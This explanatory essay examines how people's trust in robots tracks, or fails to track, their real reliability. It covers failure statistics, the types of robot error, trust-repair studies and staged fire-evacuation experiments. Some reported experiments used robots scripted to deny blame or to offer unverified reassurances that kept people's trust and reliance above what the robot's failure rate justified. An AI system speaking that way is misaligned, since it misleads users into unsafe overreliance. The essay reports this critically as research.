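The rule of three uses only the robot's record. People usually start with some opinion as well, and the beta distribution is a convenient way to combine the two. It describes how plausible someone finds each possible failure rate *p* between 0 and 1. That plausibility is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, where *a* and *b* are the distribution's two parameters, and the average of the distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

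To update it, a person adds the number of failures they see to *a* and the number of successes to *b*. The starting values therefore work as if the person had already seen the robot fail and succeed a certain number of times.

Someone who knows nothing about the robot could start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which makes every failure rate equally plausible. After 300 successes, *a* is still 1 and *b* is 301. The average failure rate is then 1 in 302, or 0.33%, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%, in line with the rule of three. But the probability that it is below 1 in 1,000 is only about 26%. A worker who started this way and now feels sure that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 handovers is much more confident than her evidence justifies.

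By the same calculation, a participant who started with an open mind and saw eight successful feedings should put the chance of the cat missing a meal the next day at 1 in 10. We can't compare that directly with an average trust rating of 7.8, which isn't a probability, but a risk that high suggests checking every other day was still a good idea in the third week.

Starting with every failure rate equally plausible is too gloomy for most real machines, since it treats a robot that fails nine times in ten as no less likely than one that fails one time in ten. Engineers who have tested a robot can reasonably start with a better opinion, but a worker can do so for worse reasons. Suppose she assumes that the robot handles parts about as well as a careful colleague and starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9,999, an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Three hundred successes change her estimate only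 to 1 in 10,300, so the record merely seems to confirm what she was already sure of before the first handover. If the robot then dropped a part, her estimate under the rule would rise only to about 1 in 5,150, while the open-minded worker's would double to 0.66%. (People who see a failure often react much more sharply than this.) The expectations that a humanlike shape encourages may have the same effect as thousands of imaginary successes.

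### Rare events learned from experience

Psychologists have studied what people do instead of these sums. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one for real.

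One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among people who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons. Across the problems, people who learned from experience chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight for its probability, while people who read a description tended to give it too much. The cat experiment offered a similar choice, with a dull drive as the small certain loss.

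Much of the explanation is that people stop looking too early. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Such a person would be right that the button was harmless in their sample.

Dirk Wulff and co-workers pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in a 2018 meta-analysis. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices based on description and choices based on experience, but some of the difference remained when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied. So a worker who has seen one failure in 1,000 handovers might still act as if failures were rarer than that.

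It's uncertain how well this applies to robots. Someone pressing a button can't see why it pays out, but a worker can see that a robot failed because a part was oily or the gripper closed too soon. Knowing the cause could make her more careful, or it could help her explain the failure away.

### When the conditions change

These calculations assume that the next handover is like the last 300. If the object, the lighting or the person changes, the failure rate can change. Suppose all 300 involved a dry metal bracket and a bare hand, and then a colleague with thick gloves takes over. Strictly, each condition needs its own count, and the count for gloved hands is zero. Some of the old record is probably relevant, since most of the task is the same, but the number 300 doesn't show how much of it is.

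This matters even more for safety, which ordinary handovers barely test. The relevant number is how often a hand has been in the arm's way. If that has happened three times and the arm stopped each time, the 95% upper bound on its rate of failing to stop is 63%. If it has never happened, there is no data from which to calculate a bound.

A worker also can't easily guess which changes will affect how often a robot fails. Many new robots run on a learned policy, a program trained on examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), earlier tests found that general-purpose policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and to the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background. A cleaner who nudges a camera might cause more failures than a broken lamp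 would, though people are much more likely to notice the lamp. A software update could also change the failure rate overnight without changing anything people can see.

Ullrich and colleagues propose a general pattern in which a system works well in the situations its designers had in mind, trust rises with every success, and people then start to use it in harder situations, where it is more likely to fail. Their example is a driver who uses driver assistance on a winding mountain road after it has done well on easier ones. At the bench, a worker might begin by waiting until the arm is still and end up reaching in while it moves. Her record of successes comes from the cautious period, so it gives her little evidence that the way she works now is safe.

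Few people look for conditions that would expose a failure. Ullrich and colleagues connect this with a reasoning puzzle called the Wason card task. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Only about 4% of people choose these two cards. Most choose the A and the 4, although nothing behind the 4 could prove the rule wrong. An ordinary handover is a little like the 4, because it fits the belief that the robot is dependable but doesn't test it very hard. A better test would use awkward parts, bad positions and a dummy hand in the arm's path.

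### From predictability to faith

If a record covers only familiar conditions, trust in unfamiliar ones must rest on something else, and a theory about couples suggests what that might be. In 1985, John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described trust between partners as developing in three stages. The first is predictability, which rests on how consistently the partner has behaved. In the second, a person moves from judging particular acts to judging character, and decides that the partner is dependable. The third is faith, a confidence about the future that goes beyond what the partner has had occasion to show.

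In this theory, "dependability" is a judgement in someone's mind, so it can be fake, as when a person judges an unreliable robot to be dependable. The inference becomes risky between the first stage and the second, because a robot that has handed over 300 brackets doesn't have a considerate partner's character, which would also make it careful about hands.

Bonnie Muir applied the three stages to trust in machines in the 1980s and tested them with people who ran simulated industrial equipment. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, write that her results showed the model was also valid for automation. But John Lee and Katrina See wrote in their 2004 review that Muir's work with Neville Moray pointed to the opposite order, with faith important first, then dependability, then predictability. The operators had read a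 description of what the automation was for, so they had a reason to trust it before they saw it operate.

If faith comes last, a new worker should be fairly safe at first, and the danger should grow as the robot's successes add up. If faith comes first, she is at risk from her first shift, and experience mostly gives her a better-sounding reason for what she already believed. The evidence on humanlike robots fits the second possibility somewhat better, but the steady rise in the cat experiment fits the first, and there is no obvious reason both couldn't happen.

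In an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues, 32 people took batteries apart with a virtual robot in a mixed-reality laboratory. While trust was growing, it was related to how reliable, dependable and predictable people thought the robot was, and to their faith in it. The experiment found no such relation for any of the four while trust was falling. This suggests that the stages may be part of how people come to trust a robot but explain little about how they stop, although 32 people is a small sample for separating four such similar ideas.

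### How reliable are current robots?

Many of the robots that companies now want to put next to people run on learned policies, which still fail often enough for most users to notice. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested such policies in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots at a table, scored by people who didn't know which policy was running.

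The researchers compared three kinds of policy. Single-task policies were trained only on demonstrations of the task being tested, pretrained policies on hundreds of tasks at once, and fine-tuned policies on those hundreds of tasks and then on the one being tested. Each success rate below comes from 50 trials.

| Task and training | Success when a person decided when to stop the trial | Success with a fixed time limit |
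|---|---|---|
| **Turn a mug upright**, single-task | 84% | 46% |
| **Turn a mug upright**, pretrained | 56% | 28% |
| **Turn a mug upright**, fine-tuned | 88% | 50% |
| **Put a kiwi in the centre of the table**, single-task | 44% | 20% |
| **Put a kiwi in the centre of the table**, pretrained | 20% | 4% |
| **Put a kiwi in the centre of the table**, fine-tuned | 82% | 70% |

The two columns describe the same trials. The robots often made a mistake and recovered, or did something else first, and a patient observer counted those trials as successes. On a production line that needs the mug within a set time, the best policy's failure rate would rise from about one time in eight to one time in two. The percentages also don't represent robots in general, because the researchers deliberately aimed for tasks with a success rate of around 50%, which best reveal differences between policies.

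They also moved the policies to robot stations that weren't in the training data for the task, replaced the familiar objects with new ones, and added clutter. In simulation they changed the lighting, cameras and textures. Success fell on most tasks. Broad training helped but did not remove the problem. In simulation, fine-tuned policies did significantly better than single-task ones on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, a follow-up by Lin, Arora and colleagues from the same institute, still describes such models as limited by how much the available robot data covers.

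Even 50 trials leave a lot of doubt. If a robot succeeds in 44 of 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 76% to 95%. Barreiros and colleagues note that intervals at this sample size are generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers that followed the field's standard practice. They most often ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested policies on a cheap robot arm, with 20 trials on each of four tasks. Two of the policies averaged 32.5% and 33.75%, a difference of one success in 80 trials.

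Short tests can also make a mediocre robot look perfect. A robot that succeeds in 88% of trials has a 28% chance of getting through ten without a mistake. Someone who films a few sets of ten could easily have a flawless one to show.

More recent results vary widely with the task. In September 2026 the company Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour managed 9%, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task it had not been trained for, and success dropped below 20% when something partly hid or covered the object. Policies with quite different designs also tended to fail in the same ways,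 so a worker who switches to another maker's robot may meet the same weaknesses.

Language models can now control robots by writing and running code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid. It succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models put five dishes in the rack in total. Someone who had watched the robot play the piano would hardly expect it to fail at loading laundry. Even a perfect score on a task meant only ten successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

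Speed is another weakness. The best of the four policies Arkhangelskiy tested took about seven times as long to move an object between bins as a person controlling the same arm remotely. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the leading language model fully finishes one in ten and needs about 30 minutes per success, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

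Playground also finds that robots are improving very quickly. On five benchmarks, the best policy now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, compared with 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Robots are becoming more reliable, but this could make fake dependability more common for a while. People who work with a robot that drops one part in eight learn to keep watching it. Once it drops only one in 1,000, most of them will go through hundreds of handovers without seeing it fail, so they will no longer learn from experience that it can.

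## Which failures do people notice, and how fast does confidence return?

When a robot seldom fails, its users can learn more from one failure than from hundreds of successes. But they correct their mental model only if they notice the failure, have some idea what went wrong, and still take it into account once the robot is working again.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In 1990 the psychologist James Reason sorted human errors by the stage at which they happen, and roboticists have borrowed his categories. In a slip, the robot has the right plan but carries it out badly, as when it reaches for the correct bracket and drops it. In a lapse, the robot starts with a good plan but loses it partway and, for example, freezes with its gripper above the bracket. In a mistake, the plan is wrong, even if the robot carries it out perfectly, as when it hands over a bracket of the wrong size.

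Anyone can see that a robot has dropped something or stopped moving. To notice that it has smoothly done the wrong thing, a person has to know what it should have done and check what it did. Such mistakes can be dangerous, as when a robot takes a gloved hand for a part and closes its gripper around it.

### Bets on a robot arm

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested how much each kind of failure lowers people's expectations. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Participants started with $10. Before each video, they bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers scored perceived reliability from −5 to +5, counting confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative.

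Each person first watched one of 11 videos. One showed a success, five showed a failure, and five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success. In the slip, the gripper did not open and the arm pushed the bottle along the table. In the lapse, the arm froze near the bottle for 15 seconds and then returned to its resting position. The three mistakes were putting a reusable thermos in the bin, a stapler in the bin, and a marker pen in a mug. Everyone then watched two more videos, in which the robot succeeded.

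| First video | Change in perceived reliability when the robot only failed | Change when it then succeeded in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| **Lapse** | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| **Mistake with the marker** | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| **Mistake with the stapler** | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| **Mistake with the thermos** | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| **No failure** | – | +1.31 |

Nearly half of the people who saw only the slip (14 of 30) or only the lapse (12 of 28) gave that failure as a reason to bet against the robot. Only 3 of the 30 who saw the robot throw away a stapler gave that as a reason. One of those 3 was confident in the robot's abilities but "not so sure it will pick up the right item".

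In the most striking case, the thermos was still standing on the table at the end of the video, yet 42% of viewers said the robot had successfully put it in the bin. Anyone who had bet on the robot then lost $2, which should have shown them that it had failed, but average perceived reliability did not fall. Violette and colleagues added the stapler and the marker after seeing how many people had missed the first mistake.

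They suggest several explanations. A thermos resembles a bottle more than a stapler does. The thermos and the stapler at least ended up in the right place, so viewers may have given the robot credit for half the task. Some viewers who saw the marker go into the mug thought the robot had disobeyed, which suggests they assumed it could understand the instruction.

People also misjudged the causes of failures they noticed. When asked whether the robot had physical difficulty moving the bottle, 29% of all participants gave an answer that didn't match what the researchers had staged, often because they mistook a freeze or a wrong choice for a physical problem. A worker who made the same error would watch the gripper when the problem was in what the robot recognises.

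The evidence that the five failures differ at all is weaker than the table suggests. The overall comparison gave p = 0.034, but after the researchers corrected for having planned three tests, it rose to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. Each average in the failure column has a standard error between 0.8 and 0.9, so the gap between the slip and the lapse could easily be chance. The thermos group had only 26 people, and some of them may not have looked closely at a short video. The study gives some reason to think people mind clumsy failures more than smooth ones, but the exact order is uncertain.

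### Two successes later

Confidence came back quickly. After the two further successes, 310 of the 326 participants (95%) bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. The 326 include people who had also seen the robot succeed in the first video. But even if the other 16 participants were all among the 145 whose first video showed only a failure, 89% of those 145 would still have bet on the robot with at least that much confidence.

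The bets can't establish that this is overtrust, though it looks like it. A lost bet cost $2 either way, so betting on the robot was the better choice for anyone who put its chance of success above 50%. Under the beta rule, an open-minded person who has seen one failure and two successes should put that chance at 60%, and should be about 69% sure that the robot's true success rate is above one half. After three successes, the figures are 80% and 94%. Participants who had seen only a failure in the first video ended up less sure, as a careful reasoner would, with an average score of 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the rest (p < 0.001).

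To detect overtrust, the researchers could have offered an alternative with better odds than a coin, such as a lottery that wins nine times in ten. They would also have needed a robot with a real failure rate. An operator controlled the arm and staged every failure, so the robot had no true reliability for people to overestimate.

Some of the reasons people gave are more worrying than their bets. One participant wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", although nobody had mentioned a repair. A robot that fails one time in three has a 44% chance of succeeding twice in a row without being repaired.

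If the arm at the bench had failed to stop for the worker's sleeve, confidence that returned this quickly could be dangerous, because ordinary handovers barely test whether the arm will stop.

### Robots that admit their failures

The robot in the betting study never reacted to its own failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested whether it helps if a robot shows that it knows it has failed. At the University of Melbourne, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with TIAGo, a one-armed robot. Each puzzle had seven flat pieces that fill a silhouette, and the robot placed four and the person three.

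The first puzzle went smoothly, and the robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or didn't close its gripper fully and moved as if placing a piece it had not picked up. These failures correspond roughly to a lapse, a mistake and a slip, respectively. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once.

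Every participant also saw the robot react to its failures in three ways. In one, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it said that "something might have gone wrong", apologised and asked the person to make any fixes needed. In the third, it named the fault, apologised and corrected the wrong placement or failed grasp itself.

Trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it more if it admitted the failure than if it stayed silent (p < 0.001 for both kinds of admission). When the robot had frozen, admitting the failure made no significant difference. Several participants had mistaken the pause for processing time, so an apology may have drawn their attention to a failure they would have overlooked.

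Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the vague admission and the full diagnosis with a correction. A sample of 54 could have missed a moderate difference, but the verbal admission seems to account for much of the effect on trust. Trusting a robot more because it admits a failure could be reasonable. A robot that can detect an empty gripper is more dependable than one that can't, because it can stop or ask for help, and the researchers had told participants that the robot could sometimes detect its own mistakes. However, they had scripted both the failures and the admissions. A manufacturer could program a robot to say the same vague sentence after any delay, whether or not it had detected anything.

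The paper also suggests that varied failures do more damage than one repeated failure. The difference was statistically significant only for how intelligent the robot seemed after its second failure. For trust, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The idea is plausible, because a repeated fault looks like an isolated problem, while three different faults suggest that a fourth may follow. But the robot was equally reliable in both groups, failing in three of the six puzzles.

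Participants who saw all three failures ranked the misplaced piece and the failed grasp as more severe than the freeze. In the betting study, freezing damaged trust more than any of the mistakes did. Much of this difference is probably due to how the freezes ended. The frozen arm in the puzzle task eventually placed its piece, while the one in the betting study's video stopped without finishing. When the arm in the video froze and then succeeded, perceived reliability rose. The misplaced puzzle piece also got in the way of people's own work, unlike the thermos in a bin.

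Even so, people working beside the robot could be unsure whose mistake it was. One participant said the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

### How severe, how early and how often

People can lose a lot of trust in a robot when its mistakes have obvious consequences. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, asked people to rate 20 imaginary errors by a home robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster instead of charging it averaged 6.18, and revealing private information to a visitor averaged 6.12. Putting a drink on the wrong side of the table averaged 2.56. In an interactive storyboard, a robot did ten tasks before an emergency, and people lost more trust after big errors than after small ones.

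People evidently don't excuse every well-executed mistake, such as putting a phone in a toaster, however smoothly the robot does it. They seem to judge a failure largely by its consequences, which is sensible when deciding how upset to be but less so when predicting what the robot will do next. The same recognition error could make an arm pick up the wrong screwdriver one day and close on a worker's hand the next. The worker would probably learn much less from the screwdriver error, although it was the safer one to learn from.

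Rossi and colleagues cite Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's argument that accumulated small errors affect people's view of a machine more severely and for longer than one big error.

The timing of failures also matters. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in the run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. But trust was more strongly related to people's own actions than to the robot's performance, so a person who drove well might trust the robot more for reasons that had little to do with the robot.

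The follow-up study *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) tracked trust during the run and found drops after early failures that end-of-run questionnaires had missed. Trust also showed inertia, meaning that it lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. If so, people are most likely to overtrust a robot just after it starts to fail and to doubt it too much just after it recovers. Displaying the robot's confidence affected when people used the autonomous mode without a matching change in their trust, which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

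Later failures may have less effect than the first. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Birthe Nesset and co-workers in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure. They also cite a 2025 study by Abdullah Alzahrani and co-workers in which people's trust in a small humanoid grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. This rise in trust could mean that people learned which errors to expect, which would be good calibration, or that they just got used to the errors.

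### Apologies, promises and explanations

Trust repair is the attempt to win back trust after a failure. A robot can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better, or deny responsibility. It can also correct the error or compensate the person for it.

What a robot says after a failure usually does little to restore trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with doing nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Repeated failures weaken the effect further. An experiment in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that after three violations, none of the strategies fully restored people's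 view of the robot's ability or integrity. These findings are rather good news for anyone worried about fake dependability, because they suggest that an unreliable robot can't easily talk people into trusting it again.

Individual experiments have found larger recoveries. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students built a foam-brick wall with help from a four-legged robot. After the robot failed to deliver a brick, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. After a failure to report how many bricks were left, the same display recovered 38%. The experiment had no group without an apology, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway.

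The students also seem to have judged the robot's warmth separately from its competence. In the delivery task, their ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s after the apology, but their ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. This fits poorly with the robot-dog experiment, where attentiveness raised people's trust in the dog's ability.

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis (Guo, 2026), compared a robot teammate with a human one. Each made a mistake in a building task, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to improve. Trust in the robot fell less and returned to its starting level, while trust in the human did not fully recover. People had trusted the robot less to begin with, so there was less trust to regain.

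The evidence on denial is mixed. In a game described in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denying a mistake repaired trust, as did justifying it and promising to do better. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites results in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair.

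Promises carry another risk. In Nesset's experiment, people lost more trust when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had said nothing. Compensating for mistakes or correcting them may be safer. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports that compensation worked better than any other strategy after repeated violations. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which robots that corrected their own errors without waiting for permission regained more trust than those that waited or did nothing.

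### When trust returns and reliability does not

Most of these experiments count a strategy as effective if trust goes up. Whether it should go up depends on how dependable the robot is, and a robot can apologise without becoming more reliable.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) analysed data from 319 people who followed a robot through a simulated office on their computers. The robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out, with or without the robot. Of those it had led directly, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of those who had taken the detour.

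An apology or a promise just after the detour made no significant difference to whether people followed the robot during the alarm. When the robot used similar words during the alarm, as people were deciding whether to follow, about as many followed it as when it had made no detour, even though it had not become a better guide. The sentence "This exit is closer" had about the same effect, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one and nobody checked.

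The difference between early and late timing was significant for the promise (p = 0.003) but not for the apology (p = 0.089). Robinette and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember what the robot had said, so the results apply to those who paid attention.

A more recent experiment makes it easier to calculate what people lose by trusting the robot. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people delivered medicine in a simulated hospital 60 times. Each time, they could send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded on its own 75% of the time, regardless of what it had said after earlier failures. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how likely someone was to have high or low trust after each message.

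| What the robot said after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial** | 88% | 0% |
| **Short explanation** | 83% | 0% |
| **Long explanation** | 74% | 10% |
| **Apology and promise** | 67% | 4% |

Denial was best at keeping trust high, and a long explanation was best at restoring it. One long explanation was that a smudge on the cameras had caused the error, that a staff member had cleaned the lens, and that the error would not happen again, even though the chance of failure on the next delivery was still one in four.

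Participants earned 50 points for a successful robot delivery, lost 100 for a failed one and earned 30 for steering the robot themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half as much as steering. Sending it would have been the better choice only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time. Yet people with high trust sent it on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complex ones. By this measure, the messages that preserved trust also kept people relying on the robot too much.

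The estimates come from only 16 people, and every robot gave a message after a failure, so the messages can't be compared with silence. Steering also took effort that the points didn't reflect, which gives some people a reason to send the robot anyway. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against having a robot deny blame when it is at fault.

### When trust has fallen too low

Under the same scoring, trust repair can be worthwhile. A robot that succeeded 95% of the time would earn 42.5 points per delivery, so someone who gave up on it after one failure would lose 12.5 points each time they steered. They would also stop seeing it succeed. In the model, people with low trust always stayed at low trust when they steered the robot themselves, but had a 21% chance of returning to high trust after the robot made a successful delivery. A message that persuades them to try the robot again could let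 them see it succeed.

Similarly, a detour on the way to a meeting is weak evidence that a robot doesn't know where the fire exits are. If the robot had live information about smoke in the corridors, people would be in more danger if only 24% of them followed it than if most did.

After a failure, what the robot says should give a careful person a reason to change their estimate of its reliability. "A technician has cleaned the lens" is a good reason if it's true and dirt caused the failure, because the robot's earlier failures are then weaker evidence of how it will perform. An apology shows at most that the robot has detected the problem, and a promise adds nothing unless somebody has changed something.

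In an article from the World Economic Forum (2023), Esterwood advises that robots should master a new task before they try to repair people's trust. He worries that they could otherwise lose that trust for good. The advice would also protect a worker who might believe the apology and reach past the arm again.

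## Do people follow a robot they have reason to doubt?

Most people who saw a robot take a detour through a simulated office refused to follow it when the fire alarm went off. Some of the same researchers later staged an alarm in a real building, using a real robot and artificial smoke, and expected people to be wary again. Every participant in their main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost.

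### The staged fire alarm

The experiment appears in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and did not tell them what the study was really about. Each volunteer followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

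The main experiment had 26 participants. For 13 of them, the robot went straight to the conference room. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before it reached the right one. A hidden researcher controlled it throughout.

While the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which now had its red lights on and its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had come in through, but all 26 participants went where the robot pointed.

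The researchers then tested worse failures with small groups. In some cases the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In the most extreme version, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance while the alarm was sounding.

| What the robot did | People | What they did during the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Took a direct route** | 13 | All followed |
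| **Got lost on the way** | 13 | All followed |
| **Broke down** | 5 | All followed |
| **Was immobilised** | 5 | 4 followed, 1 used the marked exit |
| **Pointed to a dark room** | 6 | 2 went in, 2 stayed beside the robot, 2 used the marked exit |

Most of the group sizes come from *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. Computerworld reports that all five people who saw the robot break down followed it, and Larson's *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots* describes the people who went into the dark room or stayed put. Robinette told R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. Subtracting the other groups from those totals gives the result for the immobilised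 robot and the count of two people who left the dark-room test by the marked exit.

The groups are small. Even if a fifth of all people would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, there would still be about a 5% chance of 13 in a row following it. For a group of five, the chance would be about the same if nearly half of all people would refuse. Because everyone followed the robot in both halves of the main experiment, the results can't show whether, or by how much, getting lost lowered people's trust.

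Four of the six people in the dark-room test did not follow the robot's directions, compared with one of the other 36. If the robot's behaviour made no difference, a gap that large would come up less than once in 1,000 tries. The researchers ran this test separately and did not assign people to it at random, but the result fits their conclusion that only mistakes during the emergency stopped people from following the robot. People seem to have judged the robot much more by what it was doing at the time than by what it had done a few minutes before.

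### Other reasons to follow

A person can follow a robot without trusting it much. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists possible explanations from the researchers' paper. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Young university students may also trust technology more than most people do.

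Participants may well have doubted that the danger was real. According to Wagner's slides, they rated the emergency low for realism, although the alarm noticeably changed how confused they said they were. Trust involves being vulnerable, so a student who thought the smoke came from a smoke machine was not trusting the robot with anything.

Participants could also have been trusting the university. Someone who agrees to join a study can reasonably assume that the people running it won't let a robot lead them into a fire. Testing this requires people who don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner describes a 2017 study by Booth and co-workers that did this at a university residence, where a robot asked students to let it in through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning.

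When the researchers presented the robot as a food-delivery machine, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in. Without that explanation, 3 of 16 people on their own and 10 of 14 groups did. Fifteen individuals or groups said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. So people sometimes comply with a robot even when no experimenter has invited them to, but this depends a good deal on whether the robot seems to have a legitimate job. None of these students had seen the robot fail, so the study doesn't show that people ignore a robot's past failures.

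The robot's apparent job may also have mattered in the staged fire. Larson reports that participants said they had trusted the robot because its sign labeled it an emergency guide, and that they saw it as an authority figure. In a fire, people would probably also follow a firefighter who had earlier taken a wrong turn on the way to a meeting, because firefighters don't train to find meeting rooms. A firefighter's uniform is evidence of training for fires, but a robot's sign is poor evidence that it can guide people out, because anyone can paint one on.

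It is less clear whether participants had a better source of guidance. They knew one way out, and people in real evacuations tend to leave by the door they came in through, so following the robot went against a strong habit. Most missed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. But the smoke was in the hallway they had come through, and the robot pointed away from it. Walking away from smoke towards another exit is reasonable, even if the robot pointing the way got lost earlier. All 42 participants had a robot in front of them when they met the smoke, so nobody knows how many would have gone the same way without one.

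Going into the dark room is harder to defend, since the room had no visible exit. If the two people who went in believed the fire was real, their choice is the study's best evidence of overreliance.

### A crowd going the other way

Later experiments gave people another source of guidance. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes one that people joined remotely, in a virtual building. A robot led them to a meeting room, with or without mistakes. When an emergency began, the robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right, and some of them also saw a crowd running to the left. The robot either led the way to the exit or pointed them towards another robot further along.

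| What people had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots in a relay |
|---|---|---|
| **No mistake, no crowd** | 75% | 27% |
| **A mistake, no crowd** | 60% | 19% |
| **No mistake, a crowd going the other way** | 45% | 2% |
| **A mistake and a crowd going the other way** | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, an earlier mistake lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points. When a crowd was going the other way, the same kind of mistake lowered that share by more than 33 points. People seem to have remembered the mistake in both cases but acted on it more readily when they had someone else to follow. If the same holds in real buildings, the people in the staged fire may have had doubts they could not easily act on.

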